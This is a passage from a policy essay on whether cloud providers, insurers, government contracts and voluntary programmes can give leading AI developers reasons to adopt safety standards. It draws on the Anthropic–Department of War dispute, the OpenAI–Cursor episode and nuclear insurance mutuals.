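AI developers are some way from this situation, because Google can't easily take capacity back from Anthropic before 2033. A rival would also be an awkward judge of whether a developer had been careful enough. If SpaceX stopped serving Anthropic just before a major launch and cited safety, few people would believe it, and Anthropic would have grounds to complain to the competition authorities. Any such condition would be more credible if an outside body decided who had broken the standard.

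### Cloud companies as intermediaries

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposed a version of this in which the government sets the rules. Cloud companies would protect AI systems from theft, keep records of large customers, check what those customers were doing, and act against any that broke the rules. They would not have to read customers' data. The paper argued that cloud companies can tell whether a job is large-scale training, and how much computing power it has used, from information they mostly already have.

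Under an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023, the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finished the rule. The rule wouldn't have restrained OpenAI or Anthropic, since it covered only foreign customers and required cloud companies to report training runs, not delay them.

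Developers that own their machines pose the larger difficulty. Google, for example, would have to check on Google DeepMind and report it if necessary. On Epoch's central estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about 48 percent of the compute that the five leading developers used in December 2025. A scheme that relied on independent cloud providers would have missed most of the rest. Biden's order partly dealt with this by telling companies to report large computing clusters they owned, but reporting a cluster doesn't give anyone the power to switch it off.

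Anthropic Direct could widen the gap. An investment fund that owns leased chips has neither the staff nor the access to monitor what a tenant trains on them. The data center operator could measure electricity use, but it might not be able to tell a new training run from heavy customer use. A government could have used cloud companies as intermediaries more easily in 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on ordinary cloud contracts, than it will be able to in 2030.

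### How smaller developers get computing power

Anthropic was much smaller in 2023, when Amazon and Google agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in it. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic then spent much of that money on their cloud services. A supplier that both funds a developer and rents it compute has a lot of leverage over it.

Cohere found a different backer, the Canadian government. In December 2024 the government announced up to C$240 million to help Cohere obtain computing power from a new data centre in Canada, which the cloud company CoreWeave would run. That was more than Cohere's annual revenue, even in mid-2025. The government wanted more computing capacity in Canada and wasn't trying to enforce a safety standard, but if it had made the money depend on one, Cohere would have had a strong reason to comply.

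On the other hand, a small developer can replace a supplier more easily than a leader can, because it needs far less computing power. Suppose the newcomer in the invented example spends half of its $100 million in revenue on renting H100s at $2.50 an hour. It could run about 2,300 of them all year, and many cloud companies could supply that number. Anthropic used roughly 500 times as much in December 2025, and only a handful of companies could take on a customer of that size. If one cloud company imposed a safety condition, the newcomer might simply switch to another, but the leader would have to take the condition seriously.

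That advantage shrinks when every supplier is short of capacity. By May 2026, the hourly price of an AI chip had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. A newcomer can't reserve capacity a decade ahead, and running its models on several kinds of chip may cost more than it saves. If all the cloud companies adopted the same condition, perhaps because a law required it, the newcomer couldn't avoid it by switching suppliers and would have little money to support itself while it waited.

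### OpenAI and Cursor

Many smaller firms also depend on the leaders themselves, because they build their products on the leaders' models. OpenAI used this dependence against Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, in August 2026. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying its models on 12 November. It said that Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before, so it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. OpenAI also said that it would give Cursor no new models in the meantime, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*.

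OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access. It extended the access when the deadline arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, also got access to OpenAI's most capable models. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

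On a generous reading, OpenAI got better terms by making access depend on good behaviour. But the public can't see what the new protections require, and OpenAI had other reasons to settle. Clubic relays TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI wanted the revenue before a share sale and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI. The threat also may not have been very strong. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models handled only 5 percent of Cursor's AI traffic (Hart 2026, *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12*).

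Cursor could also rely on an owner with its own models and data centres. A start-up that ran mostly on OpenAI's models would have had 11 weeks to rebuild its product around another company's models or accept whatever terms OpenAI set.

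## Whether leading developers can do without insurers

An insurer has little influence over a developer that can pay for its own losses, as Google easily can. The insurer can only refuse to cover a loss that may never happen, whereas a cloud company can switch off the developer's machines. OpenAI and Anthropic have also considered paying for their own losses, though partly because insurers won't sell them enough cover.

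### How an insurer enforces a standard

An insurer can set conditions before it sells a policy. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) reports that underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer accepts, now ask AI companies for test results, records of human oversight and model cards (descriptions of what a model does and how well). If the insurer isn't satisfied, it can refuse cover, raise the price or ask for changes. Trout notes, for example, that cyber insurers sometimes require multi-factor authentication. Once the policy starts, the insurer can inspect the company and adjust the price at each renewal.

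An insurer's strongest threat is to refuse to pay after an accident. It may do so if the company broke a promise in its application, which can become part of the policy. Suppose the newcomer in the invented example has $100 million of cover and has promised to test each new model for a month, which costs it $3 million in delay. It sees a 2 percent chance of a $100 million claim and expects the insurer to discover any breach. Breaking the promise would then cost it $2 million on average, less than the $3 million it would save, so it releases the model early. If the chance were 4 percent, the average cost would be $4 million and it would wait.

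A discount may not be enough either. People in the industry told Trout that insurers might charge 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout to cover catastrophic AI risks. At 8 percent the newcomer would pay $8 million a year, so a 25 percent discount would save it only $2 million.

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that sceptics see it as the default result of buying insurance. Trout cites a US study in which drivers who let insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30 percent safer. But Trout also reports that cyber insurers have sometimes hired lawyers who kept damaging information about their clients hidden, which saves the insurer money without preventing an attack.

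Trout's contacts said insurers spend a disproportionate share of their effort on policies above about $100 million, while small companies mostly get standard terms. If leading developers bought large policies, insurers would probably examine them much more closely than they examine start-ups.

### What changes when a company insures itself

A company that self-insures has no insurer to satisfy. Many large companies also own a captive, an insurance company that covers its parent. A captive can collect premiums, write conditions and investigate claims, but it can't put much pressure on its owner. If it raises premiums, the money stays within the group, and if it refuses a claim, the parent pays for the loss anyway. Trout expects Google DeepMind and Microsoft to use captives if a law requires AI insurance and allows them to.

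A self-insured company still has a reason to be careful, since it pays the full cost of any accident it can afford. An outside insurer matters most when the company underestimates the danger. Trout thinks this is likely in AI, because investors reward start-ups for growing quickly and founders tend to be optimistic. Insurers have more experience with rare disasters, and regulators make them prepare for such events. In the EU, an insurer must hold enough capital to have a 99.5 percent chance of surviving the next year.

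A developer that owns a captive still faces some outside pressure. The captive can buy cover from a reinsurer, which could set conditions. Customers can also push the developer to buy insurance. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the US think tank CSIS, points out that businesses routinely refuse suppliers that can't prove they have insurance. Trout adds that AI developers practically need general liability and cyber policies to sell to large companies. But a modest policy may satisfy these customers, and the insurer may never ask how the developer trains its next model.

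### What cover OpenAI and Anthropic have

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. According to Reuters reporter Dey, one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower, but all of them agreed it was far too little for the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI faced. The company had considered setting aside investors' money and had discussed creating a captive insurer. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that OpenAI had raised $60 billion by then, which is two hundred times the higher estimate of its cover.

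Anthropic used some of its own money towards a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, though EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) says it is unclear how much. The settlement equalled about 5 percent of the $32 billion Anthropic had raised, which suggests that the company could survive a large claim without much help from insurers. But the authors sued over the use of their books, so the case is weak evidence of who would pay for an accident.

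Insurers have been trying to limit what they might owe. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard business policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Some companies sell specialist cover, but only in small amounts. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays at most $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

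Insurers worry most about many claims arriving together. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. But a fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports.

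### Whether leaders refuse cover or can't get it

Reports about OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that leading developers turn to self-insurance because insurers won't sell them the cover they want. The argument that rewards bind leaders less assumes instead that rich developers turn insurance down because they have a good alternative. According to Hindustan Times, George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* also presents self-insurance as a response to insurers' refusal, and the law firm Fenwick suggests captives as one way to fill gaps in commercial cover.

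A high price can make it hard to tell whether the insurer refused cover or the developer chose to go without it. Suppose an insurer offers the leader in the invented example $2 billion of cover for $200 million a year. If the leader puts the chance of a claim that large at 2 percent a year, it expects to get back only $40 million a year. A smaller company might pay the extra $160 million to avoid ruin, but the leader could survive the loss, so it would probably decline. It would be choosing to self-insure, but only because the insurer, with little data, charged a very high price.

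Offering cover can influence leading developers only if they want it. If they want it and can't get it, an organisation that found a way to supply it could ask for restraint in return. At present, though, many exclusions apply to careful and careless companies alike, so they give developers no reason to be careful.

Leading developers buy some specialist policies. Hindustan Times explains that even a small policy can reassure regulators and investors because it shows that an outsider has assessed the risk, often by testing the model in simulations. A captive insurer can't provide that reassurance. An insurer could use the demand for these policies to ask for better tests, but the leader in the example is unlikely to accept a $1 billion delay to get a small policy.

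### Who could pay $20 billion

Trout works for an insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which didn't fund his research. He puts the most insurance a developer could conceivably buy at $20 billion, because the largest single policies, for businesses such as airlines and nuclear plants, pay out a few billion dollars, and some companies hold several. He then asks which developers could pay a judgment of that size themselves.

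Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly do without insurers. Many start-ups couldn't, because a bankrupt company can't easily sell its software or reputation to pay its victims, and California law lets its staff leave for a competitor. Trout was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, but by one estimate it had lost $5 billion the year before. After a $20 billion judgment against OpenAI, its investors might have put in more money, or they might have rushed to sell, which could have bankrupted it.

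Insurance helps victims most when the company has few assets. Suppose an accident causes $300 billion of harm and the developer has $20 billion of cover. The insurance raises what victims can recover about a hundredfold if the developer has $200 million in assets, but by only 10 percent if it has $200 billion. This is why Trout expects insurers to reduce the problem at smaller firms but hardly at the largest.

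However, as Shavell concluded, firms that can't pay for the harm they might cause have less reason to insure against it. Trout therefore thinks the law has to require them to buy insurance.

His figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are badly out of date. When he wrote, a $20 billion judgment would have equaled a third of Anthropic's valuation. It would now equal about 9 percent of the $213 billion in cash and investments that Anthropic expected to have after its share sale, so Anthropic is now among the companies that could pay it. But Anthropic has promised much of that money to suppliers. Once its five largest computing deals reach full size, $20 billion would cover about ten weeks of payments on them.

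OpenAI's position has also improved, and it could probably pay too. Reuters's *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (September 2026) describes a fundraising round that alone could cover the whole judgment. But Trout's warning about nervous investors still applies, since an accident on that scale might scare away the people OpenAI was asking for money.

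Neither company is safe from a much larger judgment. Specialist insurers told Hindustan Times that the biggest AI companies' potential liabilities run to tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. A $300 billion judgment would exceed all of Anthropic's cash and investments, even with $20 billion of insurance added. Trout concluded that the largest firms can pay any loss insurers could cover, and that a loss too large for those firms would also be too large for insurers. That conclusion now applies to Anthropic and probably to OpenAI.

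Trout thinks the race for customers and the neglect of rare disasters do more damage than developers' limited ability to pay for accidents. He guesses that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He thinks insurers could help with both problems even at the richest developers, if the law made those developers buy cover.

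### Cover for AI agents

The insurance that is easiest to buy covers much smaller risks. AIUC links its policies to AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The natural buyers are companies that sell agents to other businesses, because a certificate and a policy help persuade cautious customers. In late 2025 Trout found that AIUC and its competitors covered only small and medium-sized accidents that harm customers. Although his employer would probably have preferred a different conclusion, he thought this market was working well enough that a law forcing companies to take part would be hard to justify.

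Many companies that sell agents build them on a model from a leading developer such as OpenAI. An insurer can make such a company test its agent or limit what the agent may do, but the company can't make OpenAI delay the model. The insurer could still affect OpenAI indirectly. Bloomberg Law notes that some AI policies cover only a model the customer has named in advance, so an insurer could decline to cover agents built on a model it considered unsafe. If enough insurers declined the same model, its developer would lose sales. The developer could much more easily ignore one small insurer, and in either case it could still use the model for its own research.

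### How nuclear operators came to police each other

US nuclear power is the best evidence that insurance can help discipline large companies. Electric utilities were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. It required operators to carry liability cover and promised government help with the largest losses. Insurance companies formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those that do badly.

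This didn't prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The public and regulatory backlash hurt every operator, including those with good records. The industry then created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards, and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual, which is an insurer that its customers own. The two organisations put pressure on an operator in stages:

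1. INPO inspects the plant and gives the operator a report card with recommendations.
2. Other operators press a poor performer to improve, because an accident at its plant would hurt them as well.
3. NEIL takes the inspections into account when it decides whether to insure the plant and how much to charge. It sells policies only to members of INPO.
4. If the operator still doesn't improve, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can revoke its licence.

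The last step makes the others more credible. INPO once passed damaging information to the commission, which led to the dismissal of a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer. Trout considers the result an unusually effective case of an industry regulating itself.

Shared costs alone hadn't been enough to make operators police each other. A 1975 amendment made every operator help pay for a major accident at any plant, but only after it happened. The operators set up a mutual and began policing each other only after Three Mile Island. Trout sees this as evidence for mutuals and for premiums that companies pay in advance. This could equally be evidence that a frightening accident changes how companies behave, since the new organisations followed the accident so closely.

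Operators that police each other may also protect each other from scrutiny. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the manufacturer of its reactors, embarrassing details about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and the case ended abruptly.

AI lacks several of the conditions that made this system work.

| Condition | US nuclear power | Leading AI developers |
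|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | The law requires liability cover | No equivalent requirement |
| A common inspector | INPO, whose inspections inform NEIL's prices | Evaluators work under separate agreements with each company |
| A regulator behind the inspector | The commission can revoke a plant's licence | Developers need no comparable US licence |
| Shared damage from an accident | Every operator suffers | Every developer may suffer, but rivals may also gain customers |
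| Competition | Mostly regional monopolies when the system began | Developers race for the same customers |

The last difference is probably the hardest to remove. In the 1980s, a utility that shut a reactor for repairs lost money, but its customers couldn't easily buy electricity from another company. An AI developer that delays a model can lose customers within weeks. Its rivals would gain from the delay, so if they ask for one, the developer has good reason to wonder whether safety is their motive.

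Nuclear reactors are also easier for insurers to inspect than AI models. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear insurers' premiums that they expected about one serious accident for every 400 years of a reactor's operation. A government-commissioned estimate had put the figure at one every 20,000 years, and later accident records supported the insurers. Insurers can therefore price disasters they have rarely seen. But a reactor runs for decades with much the same design, whereas AI developers replace their best models several times a year. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose objection Trout discusses, doubt that insurers could tell how risky each AI company's technology is.

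### Compulsory cover through a mutual

Trout wants to adapt the nuclear system for AI before AI has an accident like Three Mile Island. A law would require a few frontier developers to each carry perhaps $2 billion or more of insurance against specified catastrophes. Policies couldn't exclude risks such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers would need strong finances to qualify, and pure captives, which insure only their parent company, would be ineligible.

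Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell policies much larger than $500 million. Trout would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual. If they failed to agree, the government would make insurers cover them through a joint pool, which would probably charge more. He thinks the threat of the pool would help developers cooperate.

A law requiring developers to insure through the mutual would change a leader's choice much more than a discount could, because the leader couldn't use a captive or go without cover. Suppose the mutual tells the leader to either wait a month, which would cost $1 billion, or lose its insurance. If the leader can't legally operate uninsured, losing cover for a month would cost $5 billion in sales, so it waits. It would still wait if a rival's launch raised the cost of delay to $3 billion. The mutual's power comes from the law, so it doesn't matter that $2 billion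 is a small sum for the leader.

The members might not use that power well. A mutual with few members would depend on each of them for much of its income, and they might agree to set easy conditions. They could also be too strict with a developer that had just reached the frontier, which would have to join an insurer run by its rivals and might have to show that insurer confidential information.

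A single insurer for the whole industry also has less reason to raise normal safety practice if courts hold a developer responsible only when it falls below that practice. Trout expects such an insurer to make the worst companies meet the existing standard, but not necessarily to improve it. He prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

The government would also have to enforce the law against companies it considers vital. Trout notes that administrations of both parties increasingly treat AI as critical to national security and the economy. The nuclear commission could close one plant without ending the country's nuclear programme, but a government might be much less willing to shut down OpenAI because its insurance had lapsed.

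## Whether leading developers can do without government contracts

A government may hesitate to shut down an uninsured developer, but it can much more easily buy from another one, so public buyers could favour developers that follow a safety standard. A leading developer can ignore this incentive if it can do without the sales. The closest thing to a test is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), although the Department wanted the company to drop restrictions rather than add them.

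### How much the contracts are worth

In July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Department may have paid much less, but even the full $100 million a year soon became a tiny share of Anthropic's revenue. Two of the figures below come from Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026), which attributes them to unnamed people familiar with the matter.

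| Date | Anthropic's annualised revenue | Source | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | About $2 billion | Trout | 5 percent |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | Bloomberg | 1.1 percent |
| Early March 2026 | Over $19 billion | Bloomberg | 0.5 percent |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About $46 billion | Press coverage of its share sale | 0.2 percent |

Anthropic's estimates of its government business are higher. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its public sector work, said in a March 2026 court filing that the company would immediately lose more than $150 million a year from existing and expected Department contracts. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that he expected more than $500 million a year from the public sector as a whole in 2026, and multiple billions within five years. Anthropic is suing over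 the lost sales, so it has a reason to estimate them generously. But even $500 million was only about 3 percent of its revenue at the time.

The same agreement could decide whether a smaller developer succeeds or fails. At $100 million a year, it would have equalled Cohere's annualised revenue in mid-2025. Suppose the newcomer in the invented example earns half of its $100 million from public buyers. If they all left, it would still have to pay its staff and cloud bills with half the income, so it would probably accept almost any condition it could afford to meet.

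### What the Department demanded

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. By January 2026 the usage policy for the Department allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Department platform, officials told Anthropic to remove every remaining restriction and accept "all lawful uses".

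Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei told the Department that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

Officials saw the restrictions as a private company's attempt to control military decisions. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February 2026 that other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

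Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Department, anyone affiliated with the Department, or any other agency. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since he would be calling the company a danger while treating it as essential.

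Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Department and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and banned every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Several agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, began ending their use of Claude within days.

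### Losing a contract and losing other customers

If the Department had simply let the agreement end, Anthropic would have lost a reward worth up to $100 million a year. Hegseth's ban on contractors was a penalty that could cost Anthropic far more. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times the agreement's maximum yearly value.

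Some of the damage came from customers with no obvious connection to the military. The Standard reported that by March the dispute had disrupted talks with financial institutions over contracts worth about $180 million in total. One financial technology company halved a $10 million contract. A partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a rival's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, and Anthropic said it expected to lose $100 million in future sales as a result. These figures come from Anthropic's executives, and some of the lost sales might have fallen through anyway.

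In Oliver's terms, the agreement was part of *R*, the reward for cooperating, while the ban added to *N*, the penalty for refusing. The leader in the invented example would need another $900 million in incentives to accept a month's delay. The threat of losing a contract worth $100 million a year wouldn't be enough, but the threat of a penalty that cost it $2 billion in profit would.

Anthropic refused even though Hegseth had threatened it with the designation. Perhaps no plausible penalty would have changed its decision, or it may only have expected to win in court. Suppose the leader in the example faces a $3 billion penalty but thinks there is a 75 percent chance that judges will block it. The expected penalty is then $750 million, less than the $900 million needed to change its decision, so it refuses.

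### How the courts ruled

The government designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement statute | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct can be a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
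| Effect | The court permanently blocked the designation and the wider bans | The designation remains in force |

In California, Judge Rita Lin had already blocked the government's wider measures on 26 March, less than four weeks after the announcements. In August she found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and that they had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. But Lin stressed that the Department was free to choose another supplier.

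The appeals court took a much broader view of the government's powers. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for its views on AI policy, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority thought training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation, even without bad intent. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not safety restrictions that an American company builds in openly.

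The two courts also seem to have understood the restrictions differently. Lin found that the limits in the Department's usage policy were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Department used Claude. Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its terms through training, so a defence system that relied on Claude might fail when the military needed it.

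On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, contractors can do other business with Anthropic but can't use Claude in their work for the Department of War.

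### Whether Anthropic's growth settles the matter

Anthropic refused the Department and kept growing. Its annualised revenue rose from about $14 billion a few weeks before March to about $46 billion in the second quarter, and Sacra puts its valuation in May at $965 billion. The appeals court declined to suspend the designation in April. It called the financial risk to Anthropic "relatively contained", although it thought the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

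The government's lawyers made much the same point in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, noting that Anthropic's valuation had risen. The court wasn't persuaded, because it had blocked the wider measures before they could do their full damage. That reasoning seems right for the ban on contractors' other dealings, which lasted less than four weeks. Anthropic's growth is therefore very weak evidence of whether a leading developer could survive a lasting ban of that kind.

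The growth is better evidence about the narrower designation, which no court has suspended. But the Department gave its offices 180 days from early March to remove Claude, so some may have paid for it throughout the second quarter. It is also unclear how many contracts Anthropic lost. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the Department cancelled them, while the government told the California court that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. Even losing all of the $150 million a year that Ramasamy expected from the Department would have made little difference to Anthropic, which was adding billions in revenue every month.

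Arbel drew the opposite lesson in April, citing the dispute as evidence that federal purchasing can be "incredibly consequential even for market-leading AI labs". He gave no revenue figures, and the largest losses Anthropic feared came from the ban on its other customers. A safety advocate who wants to use procurement as a reward can't count on effects that came from a penalty, especially one the government admitted it had no statutory power to impose.

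Earlier events support Arbel better. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions before anyone threatened it with a designation, so the prospect of more government work may have changed its behaviour on everything except the two points it cared about most. It may also have decided that the other restrictions weren't needed. The participation condition predicts this pattern, because a modest reward is enough to persuade a leader to make minor concessions but not major ones.

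Contractors responded much more strongly than Anthropic did. Many began looking for ways to stop using Claude, and trade associations told the California court that their members had to redesign products to keep their military contracts. These companies depended on government customers and could switch to another model, so they had much more to lose by refusing than by complying. Their reaction fits the argument that incentives work best on firms with few alternatives to government business, although some of these firms were large defence contractors rather than small companies.

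### What one dispute can't show

Anthropic is only one company, and an unusual case because it said that dropping the two restrictions would betray the reason it was founded. A developer less attached to them might have signed. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the time Anthropic lost its access. That agreement included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to staff.

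We also don't know how fast Anthropic would have grown without the dispute. Some customers left, but others may have admired the refusal and bought more. The company was growing so quickly that even a $2 billion loss would be hard to see in its total revenue.

More importantly, the government wanted fewer limits on how it could use a model. A safety condition would require more care, and people inside the company would feel very differently about refusing it. Anthropic gave up money by standing by its principles. If a government had instead offered it a contract for delaying a release, accepting would have been consistent with those principles, so it might have accepted a much smaller reward. But the delay could have cost far more than the two restrictions did, and the $100 million a year would have covered only a small part of that.

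A government's threat to stop buying from a leading developer is also weak if it can't easily do without that developer's best model. It would have much less trouble replacing the newcomer. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) says Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Department's classified systems. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. In April, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it.

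### Clearances, security help and goodwill

Governments can also offer benefits that a rich developer can't buy elsewhere. A leader can hire an excellent security team, but no private company can sell it classified information about which foreign spies are trying to steal its models. To receive this information, a company generally needs people with security clearances. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance, which let it support classified projects. The faster clearances that Arbel proposes could therefore save a developer a lot of time.

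A government would hurt itself by withholding security help. If China stole a powerful model from a careless American developer, the United States would suffer as well as the developer. Officials would presumably warn the developer of a threat whether or not it had met a safety standard, so the warning wouldn't give it a reason to comply. A security clearance is easier to withhold, but a government that wants to use the developer's model on classified systems needs the developer to have one.

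Political goodwill is harder to value, but it may be one reason Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their testing agreements with the government. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before releasing it outside the company, gave government partners access, and spent heavily on securing critical software without charging national security customers. It did this while suing the government, which suggests it wanted more from the relationship than payment, though it also had a responsibility to limit the harm its model could do.

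Government goodwill doesn't seem to last long enough to be a dependable reward. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is more than the Department's agreement could have paid it in a year, yet the president still called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company".

In 2026 the Department's terms also discouraged some kinds of caution. In January Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the appeals court's ruling could let the government use the 2018 law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its plans. A developer can still delay a release and then accept the clause, but one that trains its models to refuse tasks it considers dangerous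 now risks losing government work, and losing as customers the contractors who use its models for that work.

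## Which firms join voluntary safety programmes, and which change what they do

In older industries, large companies were often the most likely to join voluntary safety programmes, though they should be the ones that stay out if they respond less to rewards than small companies do. Most voluntary programmes offer much less than a government contract, often just public recognition or an easier time with regulators.

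### Separating who joins from what joining does

Companies that join a safety programme usually differ from the others before it begins. Suppose members of an AI safety programme test each new model for ten weeks on average, and other developers test for four. Let *Y<sub>M</sub>* be how long members test, *Y<sub>N</sub>* how long non-members test, and *Y*<sup>0</sup><sub>*M*</sub> how long members would have tested without the programme. The gap is then

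$$Y_M - Y_N = (Y_M - Y_M^0) + (Y_M^0 - Y_N)$$

The first bracket is the programme's effect on its members. The second is selection, the difference between members and non-members that would have existed without the programme. If members would have tested for nine weeks without the programme, it added one week of the six-week gap and selection accounts for the other five.

Researchers cannot observe how long members would have tested without the programme, so they often compare how members and non-members changed. If members went from eight weeks of testing to ten after the programme began, and non-members went from three to four, the estimated effect is one week, because members added two weeks and non-members added one. This assumes that without the programme, members would also have added one week, for a total of nine. The estimate is too high if firms join because they already plan to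 improve, and too low if non-members copy the members.

The Voluntary Protection Programs run by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, show how much selection can matter. Member workplaces are exempt from routine inspections, which is a selective incentive. OSHA has reported that their rates of injuries serious enough to disrupt someone's work are about half the average for their industries. But a workplace generally needs below-average injury rates to join. If rates in an industry are spread evenly between zero and eight injuries per 100 workers, the average is four, and the workplaces below that average have a mean rate of two. If those workplaces joined, their mean rate would already be half the industry average on the day they did so.

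The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2009 that OSHA hadn't properly evaluated the scheme. It also found that some workplaces had stayed in it after deaths linked to serious safety failures. The low injury rates are therefore poor evidence that joining makes a workplace safer, whatever its size.

### Large chemical companies joined and improved more slowly

The US chemical industry started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company couldn't repair its reputation alone.

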